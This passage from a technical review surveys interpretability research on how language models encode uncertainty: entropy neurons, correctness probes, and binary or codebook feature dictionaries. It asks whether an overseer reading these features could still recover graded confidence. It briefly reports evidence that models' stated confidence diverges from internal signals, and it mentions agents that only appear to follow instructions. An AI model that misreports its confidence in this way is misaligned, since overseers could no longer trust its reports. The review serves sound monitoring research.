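A second process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which imply the same prediction for the next token. The distances between beliefs inside the transformer matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network holds uncertainty that doesn't show up in its next-token predictions. But the regression succeeded only on the activations of all layers joined together, not on those of any single layer.

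These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that the full set of probabilities for natural language would not fit in the residual stream, so a model would have to compress it. They didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs that can be recovered by regression.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) qualifies this picture with a study of a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. The model's attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, adds a separate correction for each one, whereas Bayes' rule would update the belief token by token. As a result, the attention output forms a different fractal from the true beliefs. An MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token's numbers separately, then turns that output into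 a close match for the true beliefs. Since the MLP has nothing else to work from, the attention output must already contain the belief information in a distorted form.

Unaltered networks also discard some of this uncertainty. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained transformers on five hidden processes running at once. Tracking every combination takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10, and the trained networks used about 10. When the processes weren't independent, separate tracking lost the correlations between them and made predictions worse. The networks still tended to track the processes separately early in training and added dimensions only gradually.

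Evidence from a model trained on ordinary text is weaker. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, for groups of SAE features whose combined activity fills out a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, and found 13 candidates. In 5 of them, position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the group's best single feature did, either near the corners or in the interior. None of three randomly assembled groups met this standard. In the other 8 candidates, the best single feature did better on most tokens. The 5 positive results show that several numbers together can predict better than any one of them, but not that the numbers are probabilities. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that language models' beliefs about numerical data lie on curved surfaces in activation space, so a straight-line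 reading can distort them even when the information is there.

### Neurons that turn confidence down

In all of that work, uncertainty is represented by directions that combine many numbers. Entropy neurons are the best-documented case of single neurons whose activation size changes a model's confidence. Their effect depends on how a transformer produces its output.

The last steps are the same for every token. A normalization called LayerNorm subtracts the mean from the residual stream and divides by the standard deviation. A matrix called the unembedding converts the result into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum to get probabilities. Dividing all the logits by the same number greater than 1 flattens the probabilities but leaves their order unchanged.

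In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP that have large output weights but almost no direct effect on any logit. These neurons add to the residual stream in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. A larger activation adds more length in these directions, which raises the residual stream's standard deviation. LayerNorm then divides everything else by a larger number.

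Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 4, 2 and 0 when the neuron is silent, and that the neuron's contribution is at right angles to everything else. If the contribution is *m* times as long as the rest, the divisor grows by a factor of √(1 + *m*²):

| Neuron's contribution (*m*) | Divisor | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
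| 1 | 1.41 | 77% | 19% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| 3 | 3.16 | 55% | 29% | 16% |

The prediction stays the same in every row while confidence in it falls.

To check that the effect runs through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons at their average activation, once with LayerNorm's divisor free to respond and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor substantially altered the resulting change in the model's loss for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2.

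In one experiment, the researchers repeated a string of 100 tokens to make a sequence of 200. On the second pass, GPT-2 Small can copy what it has already seen, and its predictions become much more confident. The researchers then stopped one neuron, number 2378 in the last layer, from rising above its first-pass average. The entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell by as much as 70 percent.

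However, that neuron would make a poor uncertainty gauge. It is more active on the repeated passage, where the model is more likely to be right, because it counteracts confidence that comes from elsewhere. On ordinary text, it slightly worsens correct predictions and limits the damage from confident wrong ones. An overseer who took high activation to mean that the model is unsure would often mistake confidence for uncertainty.

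Stolfo and colleagues also described token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. When a model has little information about the next token, its output tends to resemble the token frequencies in its training text, and these neurons move the output toward or away from those frequencies. One such neuron in Pythia 410M, a small open model, lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens. This works apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them brings the output closer to the true frequencies.

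Follow-up studies have found limits to what these neurons explain. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) fixes the three strongest in GPT-2 Medium and reports that entropy falls by more than 3 percent while loss changes by only 0.1 percent, as the theory predicts. In versions of the model retrained to work without LayerNorm, fixing them has almost no effect. Those versions are overconfident, but losing these neurons' effect doesn't fully account for it, because fixing the three neurons in the original model brings its entropy to the retrained model's level but leaves a 2 percent gap in loss. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds nearly the same entropy neurons before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so they can't explain why that training changes confidence. For token frequency, *Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports that a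 small group of neurons with an outsized influence on rare tokens forms during training.

### Probes that read correctness

Entropy neurons affect confidence in the next token, but an overseer usually cares whether a whole answer is right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) draws this distinction and borrows two competing accounts of confidence from neuroscience. In a first-order account, a model's stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer. In a second-order account, it draws on separate signals. Probes can help decide between the two accounts by testing what the activations contain beyond the stated confidence.

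Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast world events and state the probability that each forecast is correct. They trained a probe on one middle layer to predict correctness from how the activations vary together across the tokens of the model's written reasoning. Over 3,020 forecasts, the probe was better calibrated than the stated probabilities, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044 against 0.093. But the two distinguished correct from incorrect forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758.

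When two confidence measures rank answers equally well but differ in calibration, the model appears to be misreporting its uncertainty. When the model stated 93 percent confidence, it was right 70 percent of the time, and when it stated 75 percent, it was right 44 percent of the time. An overseer with labeled examples could correct those numbers without looking inside the model. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) compared a probe on raw neurons with the model's highest output probability. Both had AUROCs near 0.81, but the probe's calibration error (ECE) was 0.029, while the output probability's was 0.124. Recalibration cut the output probability's error to 0.022, slightly below the probe's.

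Sometimes, though, the activations hold distinctions that the stated confidence lacks. Sarfati and colleagues repeated the experiment on GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose open model, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.783, against 0.691 for stated confidence. No remapping of the stated numbers could close that gap. The probe kept its advantage after they removed cases in which the model's reasoning had already revealed its probability. On a smaller GLM model, a similar difference shrank after such cases were removed and might have been due to chance. On mathematics problems, the result was mixed for a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The probe ranked answers better (0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative), but recalibrated stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.125 against 0.143).

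In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared a model's internal signal of accuracy with the confidence it stated. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each question 50 times and fitted a linear probe to predict the share of correct answers from its activations. The probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, so the activations distinguish questions the model usually gets right from those it sometimes gets right. A second probe, for stated confidence, used a direction almost perpendicular to the first, with a cosine below 0.04. This alone is weak evidence of separate systems, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Comparing average activations in high- and low-scoring cases gave stronger evidence. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for confidence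 and accuracy partly agreed, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63.

Pushing the activations along the confidence direction changed the model's stated confidence. For Mistral-7B on mathematics problems, the average moved from 65 percent down to 23 or up to 99, depending on the push. When Miao and Ungar set the push according to the accuracy probe's estimate, calibration improved four- to sevenfold. The activations already held graded information that the model's stated confidence did not reflect.

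Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found the same kind of gap in five open models. After the model had answered, linear probes had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the model's stated confidence, by 0.17 on factual questions and 0.18 on logic, but by only 0.06 on mathematics. The probes worked best in the middle layers, and their calibration often worsened toward the end of the network. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) also finds the middle layers most informative and reports several distinct uncertainty directions within one model. A monitor attached only to the output, or to one direction, may therefore miss some of the model's uncertainty.

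All of these probes read whole vectors, which have thousands of numbers per token and are often averaged over many tokens. A probe's weighted sum can be finely graded even if every number it combines is close to on or off, so a probe's success is little evidence of how graded the individual units are.

### What a weak activation means

A binary sparse coder reduces each sparse feature to a bit, so what it would lose depends most directly on what the strength of a feature's activation means. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and had another model grade how well the text that activated a feature fit the feature's label. For the four features they graded, text that produced strong activations fit the label very well, and the fit worsened as activations weakened. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge,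 for example, responded most strongly to references to the bridge and more weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

One possible explanation is that a feature's activation strength represents confidence that the concept is present. Another is that a feature responds most to central examples of the concept and less to related ones. The dictionary could also have separated concepts badly, features could interfere with one another, or the label could be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly in weak activations.

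What a threshold removes depends on what activation strength represents. If strength represents confidence, an on/off value erases part of the model's uncertainty. If it represents relatedness, an on/off value merges the Golden Gate Bridge with things that resemble it, even though the model may have been quite certain which was which. If weak activations are mostly interference, a threshold removes noise. Templeton and colleagues offer some support for this last possibility. They found that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error. But their procedure keeps the sizes of the activations above the cutoff, so it supports removing weak activations more than it supports making outputs on/off.

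An overseer can use activation sizes without knowing which explanation is right, provided that stronger activations fit the label more often, as with the documentation-string feature that Quirke and colleagues examined. This fails when size indicates *which* concept is present. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) finds that, in neurons from a Llama model and GPT-2, different concepts tend to occupy different ranges of the same neuron's activation. A middling value might then be strong evidence for one topic rather than weak evidence for another. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports a similar problem in image classifiers. About 85 percent of the 128 units inspected responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, while earlier work that looked only at the highest activations had found 31 percent. Both papers study neurons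 rather than dictionary features, but *From What to How* (2025) finds that learned features in the image model CLIP are easier to interpret when their peak activations are stronger. It compares different features, not weak and strong activations of the same feature.

### Degree without graded units

Evidence from GPT-2 Small also suggests that some neurons are already close to switches. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) argues that the signals passing through a transformer's MLPs are continuous but that the decision about how to process them is binary. The method partly builds in that conclusion, because it converts activations to on or off before looking for patterns.

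*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes the last layer in more detail. The activations of one neuron, number 2123, form a large cluster near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. The upper cluster marks tokens on which the model has little information, such as fragments of words. Setting the neuron to zero changes perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by less than 0.1 percent, and Balogh concludes that the neuron indicates the model's state without controlling it. But 2123 is also one of the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied, and such neurons can change the model's confidence while barely affecting its average prediction quality. The small change in perplexity therefore doesn't show whether 2123 affects confidence.

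Balogh also counted how many of seven other neurons were on, using a low threshold and ignoring how strongly each one fired. When none were on, the last MLP raised the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 on average. The benefit shrank with each additional neuron that was on, and with all seven on, the MLP lowered that probability by 0.020. Together, the seven on/off values give a graded signal of how much correction a prediction needs, much as staggered thresholds do in theory.

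Finding graded confidence in a model doesn't establish that the size of any one unit's activation carries it, and even where that size clearly matters, binarizing it might not remove the gradation. An entropy neuron with two values could apply only two amounts of damping, but six of them could produce up to 64 combinations. A network trained with on/off units might also learn to represent degree across many units, while one binarized after training would have no chance to adapt. Measurements on the original network can't show whether the gradation would survive, because that depends on what the network computes with on/off units.

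## Experiments with on/off feature dictionaries

Several research groups have built feature dictionaries whose entries can only be on or off. Some use the dictionary to interpret a finished model, and others build it into a model that can adapt to it. None measured calibration, so their experiments show how binarization affects readability and reconstruction but only suggest how it affects confidence.

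### Binary sparse coders

Quirke and colleagues took a standard sparse coder and added one step. Given a model's activations *x*, their binary sparse autoencoder computes

*x̂* = *D* · Binarize(TopK(*Ex* + *b*)) + *c*

The encoder *E* and the constants *b* produce a total for each feature, TopK zeroes all but the *k* largest, and Binarize changes every positive number to 1. Each active feature then adds its own fixed vector, a column of the decoder *D*, to the constants *c*. A continuous coder would first scale that vector by the feature's strength.

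Fixing the length of the vector makes reconstruction harder. Suppose a feature would be on at strength 2 half the time and at strength 9 the other half. The best single length is 5.5, which is wrong by 3.5 every time. A binary coder can do better by using two features, one that adds 2 whenever the concept is present and another that adds 7 when it is strong. The features then still record how strong the concept is, but the second one may have no obvious label.

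TopK also means that a feature has no fixed threshold. Let *k* be 2, and suppose three features have totals of 5, 3 and 1. The second feature is on. If the third feature's total rises to 4 on the next token, the second feature turns off, although its own total is still 3. So the on/off output depends partly on what else is in the text, and an overseer can't treat "on" as a constant level of evidence. (Continuous TopK coders select features in the same way, but they keep the strengths of the ones they select.)

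Quirke and colleagues trained most coders on 10 billion tokens of text, with the sigmoid in their straight-through estimator set to a temperature of 2. They tested the coders on SmolLM2, a family of small open language models, with three training runs per setting on the 135-million-parameter version and one on the 1.7-billion-parameter version. When they trained the binary autoencoders with the popular optimizer Adam, nearly all of the features fell out of use, so they needed a different optimizer.

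Most of the results concern skip-transcoders, which add a linear function of the MLP's input to an ordinary transcoder's prediction. Because this linear path is continuous, a model with a binary skip-transcoder patched in still receives graded information that bypasses the on/off features, and an overseer who reads only those features won't see it.

Patching in the binary coders raised the model's next-token loss more than patching in continuous ones did, and the binary coders left more of the variation in the activations unexplained. The loss is cross-entropy, a strictly proper score that penalizes both misreporting and erasure. Quirke and colleagues report only the total, so we can't tell how much of the increase recalibration would repair.

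### Readability scores

To measure readability, Quirke and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of four layers. For each feature, they had the language model Llama 3.1 write an explanation based on 40 passages that activated it. Llama then used the explanation to classify 50 new passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't. It judged whole passages in the "detection" version and a highlighted token in the "fuzzing" version. The score is F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that did activate the feature with the share of activating passages that Llama flagged.

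On the 135-million-parameter model, the binary features matched or beat the continuous ones in fuzzing at every layer and every *k* when each feature counted equally in the average. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they fired, the continuous features scored slightly higher.

The reason was a group of binary features that fired extremely often and had poor explanations. In layer 9, the most frequent one fired on over half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10 percent. A feature that fires on half of all tokens gets 500 times the weight of one that fires on a thousandth of them, so a few features like that can cancel the gains from hundreds of readable ones.

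The larger model gave a different result:

| F1 score on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, features weighted equally | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, features weighted equally | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Binary features stayed ahead even after weighting, though only narrowly in detection. The problem seemed smaller in the larger model, but size may not be the reason. This was a single run, and the coders for the larger model also used a different optimizer from most of those for the smaller one.

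A high score doesn't guarantee that a feature is complete, either. One binary feature for the verb "search" scored perfectly but stayed off for several uses of the word in the same passages where it fired on others. The test missed this because the non-activating passages were random, and few of them would have involved searching. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that information is absent because a feature is inactive, since a concept may be split across several features, or a more specialized feature may take over part of it.

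### What classifiers can do with bits

Quirke and colleagues also ran a sparse-probing test, which trains simple classifiers on a few features to recognize labeled concepts. "Gumbel" in the table below is a binary variant that divides the features into *k* groups, keeps the largest total in each, and trains with a different gradient estimate. The fine-tuned coders received extra training to improve the language model's performance with the coder patched in.

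| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary (Gumbel) | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

In Quirke and colleagues' results, binary coders did better in layers 9, 18 and 27 and worse in layer 0, both before and after fine-tuning. This contradicts their statement that binary coders did worse before fine-tuning and better after it. The result depends on layer depth, and fine-tuning hardly changes it.

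A few on/off features can be as good as a few graded ones, or better, for deciding whether a concept is present. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, without retraining any dictionary. They took existing continuous features for Google's Gemma 2 models, summed each feature's strength over a whole text, and marked the feature as on if the sum exceeded 1. Classifiers trained on the full set of on/off values did about as well as those trained on each token's strongest features with their strengths intact.

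One of their tasks, predicting whether Gemma 2 9B-IT would answer a factual question correctly, is close to what an overseer wants. The predictions used only on/off features of the input. F1 was above 80 percent when the prompt included the right supporting text and fell by about 20 points when they removed or altered that text. Features from the much smaller 2B model predicted the larger model's correctness nearly as well as its own features did.

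Bits therefore carry evidence about correctness. But F1 treats a prediction made with 51 percent confidence the same as one made with 99 percent. The classifier was a logistic regression, which combines thousands of bits into a probability, so it could have produced finely graded confidence. Gallifant and colleagues had what they needed to check its calibration. Lamsiyah and colleagues list calibration tests among the stronger kinds of evidence for predictive claims about features. They also point out that Gallifant and colleagues compared their features only with a probe on the last token, and that in another study pooled features lost much of their apparent advantage once the ordinary probes also used all tokens.

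### The displacement hypothesis

Quirke and colleagues suspect that when binarization removes activation strengths, training pushes the information that weak activations carried into the very frequent features, which have no particular meaning. They consider their overall result negative, don't recommend binary coders for most purposes, and suggest dictionaries that mix on/off and continuous features.

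Information theory makes the hypothesis plausible. A feature that is on for 1 percent of tokens can carry at most 0.08 bits per token, while one that is on half the time can carry a full bit. If a coder can no longer record how strongly each feature is active and needs to store more information in the same number of features, it can do so efficiently by using features that are on more often.

Another experiment suggests that the unreadable features matter to the model. Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of a binary transcoder by readability, divided them into groups with about the same total number of firings, and switched off one group at a time. Switching off nearly any group raised the loss by a similar amount, though two very readable groups raised it more. The unreadable features therefore contributed about as much per firing to lowering the loss as most of the others. This doesn't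 establish that weak activations used to make that contribution.

Another possible explanation is that models contain signals relevant to almost every token, which any dictionary would have to represent with frequent features. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied the features that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens in ordinary continuous autoencoders. They deleted the directions these features occupy in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Almost no frequent features appeared. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of rarer features, frequent features appeared again. So frequent features reflect something in the model's activations, at least in that layer, rather than accidents of training.

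Some of these signals concern confidence. Sun and colleagues found a pair of frequent features whose combined activation closely tracks the entropy of the model's output. Removing one of the two directions lowers the entropy, but much less when the normalization step is frozen, as with entropy neurons. Such features are hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them. An overseer who discards every feature without a good label could lose the best readings of the model's uncertainty.

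Frequent features tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Together, the two features cover a line, with one feature for each side and the activation strength giving the distance. With on/off values, the pair could only distinguish left, right and neither. A binary dictionary might therefore need more frequent features to recover the distance, which would match what Quirke and colleagues observed. On this account, though, the extra features replace the graded strength of a signal that was always frequent, and have nothing to do with weak activations of rare features.

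Three experiments could separate the explanations:

- **Delete and retrain.** Researchers could delete the directions of a binary coder's frequent features and train a *continuous* coder on the rest. If the displacement hypothesis is right, the new coder's rare features should lose mainly their weak activations.
- **Remove only the weak activations.** A continuous coder could set weak activations to zero during training but keep the exact strengths of strong ones. The hypothesis predicts that very frequent features would appear even though nothing is binary.
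- **Predict one from the other.** With both coders running on the same text, the frequent binary features should predict the weak strengths of continuous features better than they predict the strong ones.

To find out which bits carry information about the model's confidence, researchers would then train one probe to predict the model's entropy or correctness from the frequent bits alone, and another to predict it from all the other bits. Quirke and colleagues ran none of these tests and say they can't prove their suspicion.

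### Penalizing frequent features

If frequent features are the problem, training could discourage them directly. In work that Quirke and colleagues cite, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on continuous dictionaries and didn't find it very promising. The approach worked better in the binary dictionary that Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*.

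Their encoder has no TopK step. A feature is on whenever its total is zero or more, so each feature has a fixed threshold. Sparsity comes from the training objective, which adds two penalties to the reconstruction error. The first penalty is

−Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of a batch of 512 activations on which feature *i* is on. A feature that is on half the time adds 0.5 to the sum, and one that is on 1 percent of the time adds 0.07. The second penalty grows when features switch on and off together, which pushes each one to carry something new.

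With these penalties, the very frequent features didn't appear. So binarization doesn't make them inevitable, but avoiding them had costs. The table compares the binary autoencoder with a continuous TopK one on Meta's Llama 3.2, with GPT-4.1 mini judging the explanations:

| Model and layer | Error, TopK | Error, binary | Interpretable features, TopK | Interpretable features, binary | Average score, TopK | Average score, binary |
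|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 2,614 | 2,249 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 2,389 | 3,370 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 2,540 | 3,882 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1,900 | 3,963 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 2,286 | 5,956 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The binary autoencoder usually found many more features with some interpretable content, but they were less readable on average, which Cho and colleagues attribute to complex features that are hard to put into words. Its reconstruction was also worse every time. Cho and colleagues describe the differences in error as insignificant, but that is hard to accept for layer 14, where a third kind of autoencoder had an error of 0.00003, more than a thousand times lower, though it may have used many more active features to reach that error.

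This fits a looser version of the displacement hypothesis, in which the harm from binarization shifts to wherever the training objective allows it. With TopK it appeared in frequent features, and here it appeared in a larger number of less readable ones. But the two projects used different models, parts of the network and scoring methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. Low reconstruction error also wouldn't show that a dictionary had found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading designs on synthetic data with known features. Three of them explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

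Cho and colleagues needed a strength for each feature to choose examples for scoring, so they took log₂ of the distance between the feature's current value (0 or 1) and its average. For a feature that is on 1 percent of the time, this gives −0.01 when it is on and −6.6 when it is off. For one that is on 30 percent of the time, it gives −0.5 and −1.7. Each feature still has only two possible strengths. They can be used to rank the features active on one token by how surprising they are, but not to rank two conversations that activate the same feature, as an overseer with a queue of alarms needs to do.

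They also tried restoring some of the gradation. Their "more-bit decoding" combines several on/off units into one feature with a strength between 0 and 1, so that two bits give four levels and four bits give sixteen. In layer 11 of the 1B model, the error fell from 0.0110 with one bit to 0.0077 with two, 0.0070 with three and 0.0066 with four. Three quarters of the improvement came from the second bit, much as a few well-placed thresholds recover most of a graded signal in theory. The encoder also grew with the number of bits, so some of the gain may come from its size. The number of active features dropped from 5,464 to 2,841.

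Cho and colleagues take this drop as a sign that one-bit dictionaries split continuous attributes, such as color, into several on/off features, which can merge again when more bits are available. If they are right, groups of related on/off features still represent degree, but an overseer would have to find the whole group to read it. They treat this as a hypothesis and didn't test it on confidence or anything like it.

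### Letting the network adapt

So far, the language model stayed fixed, and the dictionary had to describe activations that had developed without any on/off constraint. An earlier project, *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023), trained the model together with its dictionary. At chosen points in a transformer, it replaced the activations with the sum of *k* fixed vectors, called codes, from a codebook that typically held 10,000. It chose the codes that pointed most nearly in the same direction as the activations. Because this choice depends on direction and not length, the strength of the original activation is lost completely.

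Such a bottleneck can carry very little information. Choosing 8 codes from 10,000 conveys 91 bits. If each of the 8 also had a 16-bit strength, the strengths could carry up to 128 more bits, so a continuous dictionary of this size could hold more information in the strengths than in the choice of features.

The network lost only a few percentage points of accuracy when all of it was retrained to use on/off features, but far more when only the codebooks were trained. On Wikipedia text, the original model, with 410 million parameters, predicted the next token correctly 50.5 percent of the time. With 8 codes in every attention head of every layer, and the whole network retrained, accuracy was about 46 percent, similar to an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 64 codes it was 48.4 percent. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the network and trained only the codebooks, accuracy fell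 to 31 percent. Experiments that binarize a finished model may therefore greatly overstate the loss in a network trained to use on/off features. However, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, retraining means that researchers interpret a new network rather than the original one.

One of their datasets also comes close to a test of confidence. It consists of random walks among 100 numbered states, where each state leads to one of 10 others with equal probability, so a good predictor has to be uncertain in the right way at every step. By design, the lowest possible loss is about 1.16 per digit. Any loss above that is the average divergence between the predicted and true probabilities:

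| Network | Loss | Valid moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.179 | 96.8% |
| 1 code per codebook | 1.269 | 63.7% |
| 16 codes | 1.183 | 91.5% |
| 128 codes | 1.178 | 95.8% |

With 128 codes, the predicted probabilities were as close to the truth as the original network's. A network can therefore have on/off features inside and still output accurate, graded probabilities. The simple task helped, as did the residual stream, which adds up the codes from different layers and is not itself binary. With a single code, the predictions were clearly worse, but the loss doesn't distinguish between errors in reporting probabilities and errors in identifying the states.

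In the later layers of the one-code network, states that shared a code mostly had similar probabilities for the next token. Training had merged the states whose differences mattered least for prediction. That is good for the output, but an overseer may care about a difference that doesn't affect the next token, such as whether an agent is following an instruction or only appears to be. Nothing in this kind of training preserves such differences.

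Tamkin and colleagues argue that a continuous strength is ambiguous, because a higher value could mean that the network is more confident that something is present or that there is more of it. They also share the worry that codes can't express graded properties such as sentiment. They suggest that a network could get around this by activating several codes at once, using codes at neighboring tokens, or keeping separate codes for separate levels, but they don't report finding any of these arrangements in their models.

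### Suppressing features by degree

Experiments that change a model's behavior offer another way to find out whether strengths matter. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tried to make models forget one concept, such as sports news, without harming related ones. Full masking sets all the features most associated with the concept to zero. Their own method reduces each feature according to how strongly its current value points to the concept. It multiplies the value *x* by 1 − π(*x*), where

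π(*x*) = *f*(*x* | target concept) / Σ *f*(*x* | each concept)

and *f* is how common the value *x* is in texts about a given concept. If a strength of 40 is three times as common in sports news as in all the other topics combined, π is 0.75 and the feature keeps a quarter of its strength. If sports news rarely produces that value, the feature stays nearly unchanged. The formula applies only within 2.5 standard deviations of the feature's average for the target concept, where there is enough data to estimate *f*.

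Across four autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and five datasets, full masking was the least selective of five methods in 36 of 40 comparisons. With one of the larger autoencoders, full masking and the graded method both reduced accuracy on the target news topic by about 60 points more than on the other topics. But full masking lowered the probability the model gave its answers by nearly the same amount on every topic, while the graded method lowered it by 44 points more on the target. Full masking also raised perplexity by 4.8, compared with 0.2 for the graded method. The pattern was weaker for the model's ordinary neurons, where full masking was occasionally the most selective method. Fereidouni and colleagues call the probability measure "confidence", but they didn't compare it with how often the model was right, so it isn't a measure of calibration.

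These results are only limited evidence against on/off features. Full masking removes a feature altogether, including the information about whether it was on, rather than reducing it to a bit. AURA, another of the methods, reduces each feature by a fixed proportion regardless of its current strength, yet it had the best selectivity in accuracy in 14 of 25 comparisons. Much of the benefit therefore comes from choosing how far to turn down each feature, which doesn't require reading its strength on each input. Reading the strength did reduce collateral damage, since the graded method had the smallest rise in perplexity in all 25 comparisons. A direct test of binarization would run the graded method twice, calculating π once from the exact strength and once from only whether the feature is on.

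## Experiments on networks with nearly discrete units

A feature dictionary adds on/off units to a model, but researchers can also binarize the units a network already computes with. The most detailed attempt to do this in a language model comes from OpenAI's work on sparse weights. Related studies of image classifiers examine features that move toward a few fixed points during ordinary training, without any threshold.

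### A step at every node

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code, with as few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. They then wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the correct continuation. A circuit is a set of nodes, each of which is a single unit, such as a neuron, an attention channel or a value that a layer reads from the residual stream. They froze all nodes outside the circuit at their average activations.

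Gao and colleagues then inserted a step at every node in the circuit. Once the annealing is complete, the node's output is

*ψ*(*x*) = *ℓ* if *x* < (*ℓ* + *r*)/2, and *r* otherwise

where *ℓ* and *r* are its low and high values. Suppose a node's activations range from 0 to 8, and the best initial cut is a quarter of the way up, at 2. If the activations below the cut average 0.4 and those above it average 5, these averages become the starting values of *ℓ* and *r*. The step then falls halfway between them, at 2.7. An activation of 2.5 was on the high side of the initial cut, but the step turns it into 0.4.

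Throughout the annealing, inputs of exactly *ℓ* or *r* pass through unchanged. Annealing therefore damages nodes whose activations are spread out, but not nodes that already take only those two values. Some circuits need little more than two values. In the circuit for closing strings, a node is positive on a double quotation mark and negative on a single one, and an attention head copies that value to the end of the string.

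The circuits still performed many tasks after binarization, though the results were very noisy. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, those with more total parameters tended to be easier to binarize. When the total was held constant, more nonzero weights also helped, even though they made the circuits larger. So the sparsity that produces small circuits doesn't also produce two-valued nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits often fail a stricter test, in which any activation that counts as "on" should be interchangeable with any other.

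Good performance on these tasks is weak evidence that a circuit can still represent graded confidence, because the context always determines the correct continuation. An ideal model would be certain every time, so a circuit could lose all ability to represent a 70 percent chance and still do well. The random walks that Tamkin and colleagues used are more informative, since a good predictor has to spread its probability over ten possible moves.

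Gao and colleagues also don't specify whether the circuit's weights kept changing during the annealing or only *ℓ* and *r* did. This could make a large difference, since Tamkin and colleagues lost much less accuracy when they retrained the whole network.

### A circuit that counts brackets

One task is to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. Gao and colleagues traced how a model does this. Each opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head in layer 2 averages the detector's value over all the text so far and writes the result to one channel of the residual stream, where its size represents nesting depth. An attention head in layer 4 then turns the depth into something close to a yes-or-no answer.

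The last step works because the head has an attention "sink", a learned constant that competes with the tokens for the head's attention but adds nothing to its output. In the simplest case, with one token whose score is *s* and a sink of *b*, the token's share of the attention is

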